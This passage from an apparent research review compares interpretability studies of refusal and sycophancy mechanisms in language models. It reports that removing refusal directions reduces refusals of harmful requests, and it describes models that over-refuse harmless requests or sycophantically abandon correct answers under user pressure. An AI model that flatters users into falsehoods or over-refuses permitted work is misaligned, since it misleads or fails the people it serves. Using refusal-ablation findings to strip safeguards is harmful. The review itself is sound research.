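*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) made a similar comparison between language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B was trained on similar data to OLMo, but it is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 alternative MLPs in each layer, and it uses eight of them for each token.

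The tasks were IOI, completing a range of years with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding, in which the model reads where two people live and completes a sentence about one of them. For each task, Xu selected heads by what they attend to, ablated them as a group, and compared the damage with that from ablating ten random groups of heads in the same layers. The table gives the most important group in each case and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after its removal.

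| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Later year | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | Same type, −1 (but a smaller lead for right answers) | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Sequence | Successor heads, −38 | Successor heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Mostly induction heads, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

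Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and help suppress it. The successor results are weak evidence, because removing random heads from the same layers lowered Pythia's score by an average of 21 points and OLMo's by 58.

Xu sorts the groups of heads into five categories. A primary cause does the most damage when removed, at least three times as much as random heads. A secondary cause also does substantial damage, but less than another group. A correlate has the expected attention pattern, but the model has already computed the answer elsewhere. Removing an interferer improves the model's performance. Removing a null group has no more effect than removing random heads. The only clear interferer was the group first selected for variable binding in Pythia. Removing that group raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four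 of its five heads mainly attended to the first token of the prompt.

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve cases have the same primary cause with a similar effect, and that it is a mistake to ask for "the circuit for capability X" across model families. Xu compares this to asking for the protein behind vision, which differs between vertebrates, octopuses and insects. However, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads for variable binding, with fairly similar losses of 32 and 38 points. Some groups also contain more heads than others, which may be enough to make their effects larger.

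Two models can also have different primary causes but use the same algorithm. Suppose both perform step P and then step Q, but one has backup heads for P and the other has them for Q. Ablation would identify Q as the primary cause in the first model and P in the second. Pythia's results on IOI show how this could happen. Removing the name movers raised accuracy by 7 points and removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33, but removing both lowered it by 53, so the two groups seem to compensate for each other. Losing either these late heads or the early previous-token heads does severe damage, which fits two stages of one route better than the two redundant routes Xu describes.

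The numbers also need to be replicated. Xu found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57% of IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% on very similar sentences.

### Components that recur

Other evidence suggests that models share simple components. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, proposes five ways circuits in two models can correspond: they may have the same function, develop at the same time in training, occupy similar layers, connect to similar components, or have similar weights. Trott notes that induction circuits appear reliably across models and match in function, timing and relative depth. Comparing their exact locations is not useful, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer.

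Trott measured previous-token attention in four sizes of Pythia, with nine training runs of each. It emerged at very similar times in runs of the same size, and at fairly similar times across sizes. In larger models, it appeared earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak. The study did not ablate the heads, so it shows that the attention pattern recurs but not what the models use it for. Previous-token attention is also one of the simplest patterns a head can have, and all the models came from one family.

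In Xu's ablations, previous-token heads matter for at least one task in all three models, but their role depends on the task. In OLMoE, removing them lowers accuracy on sequences by 58 points and raises it on IOI by 26. Researchers studying a new model can therefore expect to find such heads, but have to test again what they do in each task. The same caution applies to more complex behaviors such as sycophancy, which seems to be organized differently in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

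Xu tested only one training run of each billion-parameter model, so the differences could come from architecture, training data or chance. Xu also trained a smaller model six times, and different heads performed induction each time. Retraining the larger models from several random starts would show whether the same type of head remains the most important for a task even when the individual heads change.

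## Is refusal one mechanism or several?

Refusing a request is more complex than completing a sentence with the right name, but the output can be just as uniform. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines 144 replies in which OpenAI's GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, and 72% of them were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

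A model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because it has no information about the subject, or because it cannot do the task. If a refusal is any reply that withholds what the user asked for, these are all the same output, and separate mechanisms behind them would be degeneracy. If the reason counts as part of the output, "refusal" covers several different outputs. Most researchers use the broader definition, since they score only whether the model refused.

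### From one direction to a cone

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction in a model's activations determines whether it refuses. They found the direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it reduced refusals of harmful ones.

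Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that there is only one such direction. They searched for directions with an optimizer instead of comparing averages. Adding more of a direction had to raise the probability of refusal steadily, and removing it had to change the model's replies to harmful requests but not to harmless ones.

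They then searched for whole regions of directions with these properties. Take $N$ directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another. All the mixtures of them with non-negative weights form a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models. Larger models may have room for more such directions because their residual streams are wider.

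A five-dimensional cone does not imply five mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends on a single score, the activation's component along one direction $w$ in the middle of the cone. Each edge of the cone then has cosine similarity $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $w$, so adding any edge or mixture of edges raises the score. A single score explains the effect of removing an edge less well. If the activation lies along $w$, removing one edge leaves $1 - 0.45^2 = 80\%$ of the score, which should change the model's behavior only when the score was already near the threshold for refusal.

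### Why orthogonal directions may not be independent

The edges of the cone are orthogonal, so removing one from an activation leaves the components along the others unchanged at that point. But if a later part of the network reads direction $v$ and writes its result along direction $r$, removing $v$ will also weaken $r$ further on. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction between the refusal direction computed from averages and a second refusal direction they found orthogonal to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

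They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the model's activation at layer $l$, and let $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ be the activation at the same layer after $v$ has been removed there and in all earlier layers. Directions $r$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer examined,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v\big).$$

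Wollschläger and colleagues looked for independent refusal directions, meaning that removing one must not change how strongly the model expresses another. They found several that came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal much more than random directions did. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of the directions accumulated, and the team concluded that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms.

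The test rules out the possibility that one direction acts by changing the other, but it doesn't show that their effects stay separate all the way to the output. Two refusal directions could leave each other unchanged but feed into the same decision, and their effects would still accumulate.

Wollschläger and colleagues also caution that they optimized all their directions for the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The optimizer might also have found directions that the model rarely uses. They showed that specially optimized text can change how strongly the model expresses one of the directions, but this doesn't establish that the model uses it on ordinary prompts.

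### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Most of this work concerns harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of prompts that call for different kinds of non-compliance, drawn from four datasets:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Safety and content policy | General safety, safety concerns, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
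| Limits of capability | Unsupported tasks, requests that treat the model as human |
| Underspecification | Incomplete requests, requests with no determinate answer |
| Over-refusal | Prompts from XSTest, a dataset of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them |

The over-refusal category is less distinct than its name suggests, because its direction apparently comes from comparing XSTest's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones. For each category, the team computed a direction from averages in the same way, using 32 prompts that called for non-compliance and 32 benign ones. They tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, but reported cosine similarities only for Gemma. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. Averaging the reported similarities by group gives:

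| Directions compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two safety categories | 0.77 |
| Two capability or underspecification categories | 0.64 |
| A safety category and a capability or underspecification category | 0.47 |
| XSTest and a safety category | 0.55 |
| XSTest and a capability or underspecification category | 0.12 |

The differences are not just sampling noise, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. It is harder to tell how much the categories have in common. All of them except XSTest drew their benign prompts from the same pool, which makes their directions look more alike. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average activations for two categories and $c$ the average for the shared benign prompts. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are at right angles and have length 1, then

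$$\cos(a-c,\, b-c) = \frac{c \cdot c}{\lVert a-c \rVert\,\lVert b-c \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

Two categories with nothing in common could therefore have a similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. XSTest used its own benign prompts, and its similarity to the capability and underspecification categories is much lower.

### The same trade-off from every direction?

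Joad and colleagues next strengthened each direction in turn and measured refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts. Both rates rose together and usually approached 100%, whichever direction they used. They describe this as a single control knob. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests. In Qwen, strengthening it left refusals of harmful prompts at the starting rate of 50% and refusals of benign prompts at 47%.

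Some of the agreement comes from steering the model so strongly that it refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues note that their main results come from the high-strength limit, and that the directions' curves differ at moderate strength. At one intermediate setting, Gemma refused 94–100% of harmful prompts with every direction, but its refusals of benign prompts ranged from 47% to 100%. In a fairer comparison, among settings where Gemma refused 98% of harmful prompts, it refused 65% of benign prompts with the hate-speech direction and 88% with the direction for incomplete requests. The directions have similar effects, but some make the model refuse more benign prompts for the same rate of refusing harmful ones.

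The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for humanizing requests replied that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. In Gemma, all 25 test replies with the humanizing direction cited the model's limits, while most replies with the safety directions cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In both Llama and Qwen, safety was still the most common reason given with the humanizing direction.

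These differences might come from the prompts' subject matter rather than the reason for refusing, so the team rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rebuilt a safety direction from prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's capability, the number of Gemma's refusals that cited its limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites toward safety had small effects, and two other rewrites of safety prompts had no measurable effect. The reason for refusing therefore influences at least some of the directions.

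### What survives without the safety signal

If every refusal depended on the same signal, removing the safety direction should affect all categories about equally. Joad and colleagues tested this on prompts that Gemma normally refused. Without the safety direction, Gemma still refused 34–45% of the prompts in the capability and underspecification categories, but only 0–15% in the safety categories. Some non-safety refusals therefore do not need the safety direction. But more than half of the non-safety refusals disappeared when it was removed, so they are not fully separate from safety refusals.

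The results for the other two models are harder to interpret, because the team used prompts that Gemma had refused and did not check whether Llama and Qwen would have refused them. Across all three models, the share of non-safety prompts still refused ranged from 11% to 49%. Llama refused 43% of the prompts in one safety category but only 11% of the incomplete requests, so its results don't show a clean division between safety refusals and other refusals.

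The team used SAEs to look for what different kinds of refusal share. For each of 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, then compared the top 1,000 from each category. They describe a shared core of latents that appear in every list, and a remainder specific to certain topics or styles of refusal. Latents in the remainder responded to requests for harassment, for predictions of exact future events, or for help with media the model cannot process.

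They put the core at 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer. This conflicts with their other tables, where two of the lists share only 731 to 787 latents, because the set shared by all 11 lists cannot be larger than the set shared by any two. Even the lower figures are far above the 61 that two random lists would share on average. But the lists include many latents of doubtful importance. When Joad and colleagues used latents to steer the model, about ten per category worked best, and adding lower-ranked ones introduced noise. The shared benign prompts may also have inflated the overlap.

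Even a shared latent may not represent the same thing in every category. A language model labeled each latent based on the prompts that activated it most. It labeled one latent "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on unsupported tasks. The latent could represent something common to both, such as a request that the model should decline, or it could respond to several unrelated things.

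### Detecting harm and refusing

A direction computed by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones could represent either harmfulness or the coming refusal, because the model usually refuses the harmful requests and answers the others. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

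In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by harmfulness. A refused harmless request resembled other harmless requests there. At the last token before the model's reply, which comes after some formatting markers, activations grouped mainly by refusal, and the same request resembled refused harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the reply. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal would lead to different answers. They added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

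| Signal added to a harmless request | Ordinary reply | Answer to "Could this cause harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps the user | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Often refuses | Shifts toward "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | Generally stays at "No" |

The two directions have similar effects in ordinary conversation and opposite effects here, so they cannot be two versions of the same signal. The refusal direction might encode a general tendency toward negative replies, which would also favor "No", but harmfulness would still be a separate signal.

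*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly orthogonal to the harmfulness direction at every layer measured, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.10.

Detecting harm and then refusing could be two steps of one mechanism, so this separation is not in itself degeneracy. The refused harmless requests are better evidence of several routes to refusal, because the model refused them even though their activations resembled those of other harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues connect this with earlier suggestions that superficial features of the wording can trigger refusal.

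It is less clear whether this route leads to the same internal state as the one for harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues' grouping suggests that it does, since the two kinds of refusal look alike just before the reply. But Joad and colleagues found one direction by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones, and another by comparing refused benign prompts with answered benign ones. The two directions had a similarity of only about 0.10. The studies used different models and prompts, and the sample of refused benign prompts was sometimes very small, so the disagreement needs a direct test.

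Some evaluations separate recognition from refusal using only the text of the reply. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that process images and text, classifies replies to harmful requests in this way:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reply shows awareness of the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Reply shows no such awareness | Blind refusal | Deflection |

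A blind refusal could mean that the model declined without detecting what was wrong. However, the judge also counts a generic refusal as showing no awareness, so it would label GPT-4o's stock sentence a blind refusal even if the model had represented the hazard internally. Only measuring the activations could distinguish these two cases.

### Refusing because a name is unfamiliar

A model can also decline a harmless question because it lacks the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) calls this knowledge refusal and traces it partly to SAE latents that respond to unknown entities, such as people the model knows nothing about. Activating the main unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that latent's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals on 100 questions about unknown entities.

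These interventions show that the signal influences knowledge refusals and can produce one even when the player is famous. Activating a latent for known entities instead led the model to make up an answer. The same refusal can therefore start in at least two ways, with a harmful request or with an unfamiliar name. In ordinary use, prompts that trigger one should not trigger the other.

Establishing a double dissociation would require showing in one model that safety refusals persist without the unknown-entity signal and that knowledge refusals persist without the harmfulness signal. Joad and colleagues came close to the second half of this test when they removed the safety direction, but their categories are broader than unknown entities, and the direction they removed may have included part of the refusal signal as well as harmfulness.

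### Several inputs to one decision

Many of these findings would follow if several signals fed into one decision. Let $h$ stand for evidence of harm, $u$ for lack of knowledge and $m$ for missing information in the request. Suppose that the model refuses when

$$h + u + m > 1.$$

Increasing any of the three eventually causes refusal, so three different directions would each seem to control it. If $h$ is removed, a question with $u = 1.2$ and $h = 0$ is still refused, but one with $u = 0.7$ and $h = 0.5$ no longer is. Removing the safety signal would therefore stop some non-safety refusals but not all, as it did in Gemma. The three signals could also be representationally independent, because none of them changes the others.

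Several studies describe refusal as a gate of this kind. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, traced a similar arrangement in nine models from six laboratories, using safety refusals and political censorship as test cases. One attention head, the gate, reads the detected content and activates other heads that strengthen the signal toward refusal. Interchange tests indicated that the gate was necessary and sufficient for its effect. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a direction for a compliant persona gates refusal in Qwen and Llama models.

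*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found a double dissociation between refusal and the ability to produce harmful content. Models that had lost the weights for harmful content also began to refuse requests merely to explain or detect harm. The paper interprets refusal as a gate and a natural fallback, so a model may refuse partly because another mechanism has failed.

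Models give different reasons for refusing, so information about the reason must still reach the output by some path. A single yes-or-no signal could not determine whether the response mentions danger or missing information. A model could have a common decision to refuse and separate signals that determine the wording, which would fit the shared and specialized latents that Joad and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues' results also fit, since their harmfulness directions varied more between types of risk than their refusal directions did.

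A model may reach the decision to refuse in different ways even when the reason is the same. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary conversation with settings in which a model can use tools, for example to run a program or change a file. The researchers could read harmfulness from the activations in both settings, but the signal had to be stronger before the model refused when it had tools. In all seven dense models (those without a mixture-of-experts design), disabling the neurons that contributed more in one setting weakened the harm signal in that setting more than disabling the neurons that contributed more in the other. The researchers had selected the neurons for this difference in contribution, so the result shows partial specialization, and many neurons may still serve both settings.

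On this evidence, refusal has several starting points, and at least the safety refusals seem to share some later stages. If the output is defined as refusal, the starting points are degenerate even if they all lead to one decision. A single label for refusal would fit best at that decision, but whether knowledge refusals pass through it is still uncertain. Researchers could test this by copying activations from the suspected decision stage into a harmless prompt that the model normally answers, once from a prompt refused for harm and once from a prompt refused for lack of knowledge. If both copies caused refusal through the same later components, that would be good evidence of a shared final stage. The reasons given in the two replies would also show whether the copied activations carried only the decision or also the grounds for it.

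## Does sycophancy come from one mechanism?

Refusals vary in their reasons, but people can usually recognize one when they see it. Sycophancy is a looser category. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, review several attempts to divide it up. Sharma and colleagues proposed four kinds in 2024:

| Kind | What the model does |
|---|---|
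| Feedback | Judges a piece of work more favorably if the user likes it |
| Answer | Gives the answer that the user has stated |
| "Are you sure?" | Drops a correct answer when the user questions it without proposing another |
| Mimicry | Repeats a mistake that the user has made |

Other researchers distinguish agreement from praise, or regressive sycophancy (switching from a right answer to a wrong one) from progressive sycophancy (switching from a wrong answer to a right one). Others distinguish agreement with specific claims from social sycophancy, in which the model protects the user's self-image, for example by validating feelings or accepting a questionable framing. These categories all describe outputs, and the underlying mechanisms may not match them.

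### Agreeing with true and false claims

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement and with praise. They defined the two kinds of agreement with a grid:

| | User says 18 − 12 = 6 | User says 18 − 12 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model repeats the claim | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model contradicts the claim | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

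A model that repeats a false claim may not know the answer. The team therefore kept only questions that the model answered reliably when the user expressed no view. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and appear in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies.

The researchers built their examples from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements, and added exaggerated praise to some of the replies. For each behavior, they computed a direction from the average activations at the end of replies that showed the behavior and replies that didn't.

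In layers 2–10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, had the same pattern. In the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, the early layers separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of agreement. The late layers correctly identified 93% of the sycophantic agreements and 94% of the genuine ones.

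If we define the output as repeating the user's claim, sycophantic and genuine agreement are the same kind of output with different internal states, which is close to degeneracy in the strict sense. Praise and agreement are different outputs, so finding that they are separate internally shows only that "sycophancy" covers more than one kind of behavior.

### Does the truth of the claim explain the split?

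Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a model with a simple bias toward echoing the user would not need to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. But a model could have one mechanism for agreement and separately represent whether the claim is true. Let $a$ be 1 if the model repeats the claim and −1 if it contradicts it, and let $k$ be 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. Suppose that the activation is

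$$x = a\,g + k\,t,$$

where $g$ is a general signal for agreement and $t$, at right angles to $g$, is a signal for truth. If the four cells of the grid are equally common, subtracting averages gives a direction proportional to $g - t$ for sycophantic agreement and to $g + t$ for genuine agreement. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert t \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2}.$$

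This is 0.99 when $t$ is 7% as long as $g$, and 0.07 when $t$ is 93% as long. We would therefore expect the geometry in Qwen3-30B if the model had a single agreement signal and a truth signal that grows stronger in the middle layers. The filter makes this explanation more plausible because it keeps only questions the model knows the answer to.

Steering is a better test of whether the behaviors have separate causes. The table shows the average change in the targeted behavior, in percentage points. The number in brackets is the largest average change in either of the other behaviors.

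| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These averages cover all layers, including many where steering did little. Depending on the model and behavior, steering was both substantial and selective at 11–63% of layers. It also remained selective after the team removed the directions for the other two behaviors.

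Steering's selective effect on the two kinds of agreement is less informative than it looks. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. The team steered sycophantic agreement upward and genuine agreement downward. A vector that encouraged agreement in general would also have raised sycophantic agreement without changing genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would have lowered genuine agreement without changing sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero.

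A test on questions about common misconceptions avoids part of this problem, because Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered this sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Adding the genuine direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The effects were selective but small, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main demonstration.

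A truth signal could still explain this result. Adding $g - t$ encourages agreement but also marks the claim as false. These effects could cancel on a true claim. If the model already represents the claim as false, marking it as false might make little difference. The steering results show that researchers can control the two behaviors separately, but not that the model has two mechanisms for agreeing.

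### What the templates leave out

The replies in the controlled data came from templates, and the unsteered model would rarely have written the sycophantic ones. So the directions may partly reflect how the model processes a false or flattering reply already in its context, rather than what leads it to write one. Steering along the directions does change the model's output, so they cannot only represent text the model has read.

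The templates also varied praise independently of whether the user was right. This prevents the two from being confused, but it could hide a common cause. If a general tendency to please the user produces both flattery and false agreement, they will occur together in ordinary conversation, and the experiment removes that correlation. The test for praise was also narrow, since the model had to complete "you are" with an adjective.

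Vennemeyer and colleagues tested less artificial conversations with SYCON-Bench, in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. They computed new directions from labeled replies in the benchmark. Adding the sycophantic direction made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on a scale of five turns, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. However, the number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 with one direction and 0.10 with the other, so this measure separated the two much less convincingly.

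### Facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides sycophantic agreement further, into factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts that the user was right. In opinion sycophancy, it takes a neutral position, then endorses the user's view. The team modeled their test on double dissociation in neuropsychology.

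A language model wrote 3,000 conversations of each type. In each one, the user stated a claim or opinion, received a reply that did not accept it, and pushed back with a message such as "No, that's not true." Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B then wrote the final reply. Another model labeled these replies, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample. The dataset for each model and subtype had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples, matched for average length.

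The team trained probes on one subtype and tested them on both. These are the AUROC scores:

| Model and test data | Trained on factual | Trained on opinion | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama, factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama, and steering gave a similar result. In Gemma, the two vectors had similar effects on each subtype. The factual vector could change factual sycophancy by 68 points and the opinion vector could change it by 64. For opinion sycophancy, the changes were 82 points with the factual vector and 80 with the opinion vector. In Llama, each subtype changed more with its own vector. Factual sycophancy changed by 22 points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector, while opinion sycophancy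 changed by 19 and 59 points, respectively. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

Even in Llama, the subtypes may not be fully separate. The factual vector changed opinion sycophancy almost linearly, although the vectors were nearly orthogonal. As with refusal, two signals could be distinct at one layer and still affect a common later stage.

Baez and colleagues also compared one combined vector with two separate vectors whose strengths they could adjust independently. In Llama, the combined vector could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% without making too many replies unclassifiable. Separate vectors reduced them to 9% and 7%. Having two settings to adjust instead of one should bring some improvement, but the gain for opinions is large enough to suggest that the distinction is useful in practice.

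### Why the answer depends on the model

The two models may have learned different mechanisms, as separately trained networks sometimes do. But each model also wrote its own replies, so the datasets differed in wording. To check how much the wording mattered, Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on the text alone. For Gemma, it scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, almost as high as the probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. So Gemma's stock phrases may have helped its probes transfer.

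The common direction in Gemma might represent apologizing or conceding, which can follow a disagreement about either a fact or an opinion. In one exchange, a user claimed that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria and then rejected the correction. Gemma apologized, told the user they were right to challenge it, and said it was malfunctioning. This counted as factual sycophancy even though Gemma never repeated the claim about the Nile.

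A model can apologize without changing its answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B whether *Tyrannosaurus* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans. When the user expressed doubt, the model apologized and switched to the wrong answer. After the researchers steered certain attention heads, it still apologized but gave the right answer. The example comes from a smaller Gemma model, but it shows why a judge should score the concession and the factual answer separately.

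### The case for a single direction

Before these studies, several teams had changed "sycophancy" with a single vector, but this doesn't establish a single mechanism. If two behaviors have directions of equal length at right angles, the average of the two has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each, so it can influence both. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain the earlier successes in essentially this way. A vector that reduces sycophancy also doesn't have to come from examples of it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that persona vectors, extracted for roles, could rival a vector made specifically to reduce sycophancy.

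Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a direction that affected both sycophantic and factual agreement in Llama-3-8B. The direction was the difference between the model's average activations before it disagreed and before it agreed. The user took each side of a topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better, in separate conversations. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time.

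Steering with Buchan's direction reduced agreement on sycophantic topics by 89% and agreement with well-established facts by 14%, although the starting rates were similar. When Buchan removed an instruction to act like a friend having a casual conversation, the model almost never agreed with both sides. Without that instruction, steering with the same direction at half strength lowered agreement with true facts from 100% to 70%. The direction apparently controls agreement in general, as expected, since Buchan computed it by comparing agreement with disagreement.

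Buchan also found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces, even though the steering direction projected almost equally onto both. But most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, while the factual ones were scientific or historical, so the subspaces might reflect subject matter rather than two ways of agreeing. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this confound by using the same kinds of questions for both.

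*Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by Vennemeyer's group, argues for unity in a different way, by treating explicit praise and social sycophancy as two measures of one tendency to flatter and affirm the user. This classifies the behaviors together but leaves open whether the same components produce both. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested whether prompts and steering vectors meant to reduce sycophancy also affect feedback and social sycophancy. Average positivity in feedback ranged from 21% to 55% across its tests, while average social sycophancy never fell below 87%. An intervention can therefore change one kind of sycophancy and leave another nearly unchanged.

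### What the attention heads add

One component can write in several directions, so separate directions do not establish separate circuits. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between pairs of contrasting prompts. In the five models compared, many of the same heads ranked highly for agreement with false claims and for agreement on contested opinions, but the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly orthogonal, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.14. The shared heads may matter less for agreement on opinions, since disabling them had only small and inconsistent effects on it.

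Pandey found that disabling heads in Gemma-2-2B that responded to both false statements and users' false beliefs raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while the model's accuracy in judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%. These heads seem to help the model resist false claims, which fits the idea that genuine and sycophantic agreement differ partly in a signal about whether the claim is true.

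But recognizing the truth is different from resisting pressure. Genadi and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B along a "truthful" direction improved its answers both before and after the user objected, but did not reduce the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. Steering selected attention heads along a direction computed from sycophantic reversals did reduce that share, from 40.7% to 34.4%. Steering the residual stream along probe directions did not help, even though a probe there detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy.

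Chen, Ying and colleagues traced the process in more detail, using multiple-choice science questions. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied activations from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it. As a control, they swapped the labels of two choices, which changed the correct letter without introducing an opinion.

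In Llama-3.1-8B, copying activations began to undo the effect of the user's opinion around layer 12, while the control had no effect until layer 17. The model therefore picks up the opinion before it retrieves an answer. Early "opinion heads" carry the user's suggestion, and later heads retrieve whichever answer the model will give. Ablating a few opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

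They then changed how the user exerted pressure, and compared the early heads' effects with those in the original test:

| Form of pressure | Correlation of heads' effects | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a free-form question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion stated after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion that describes the answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
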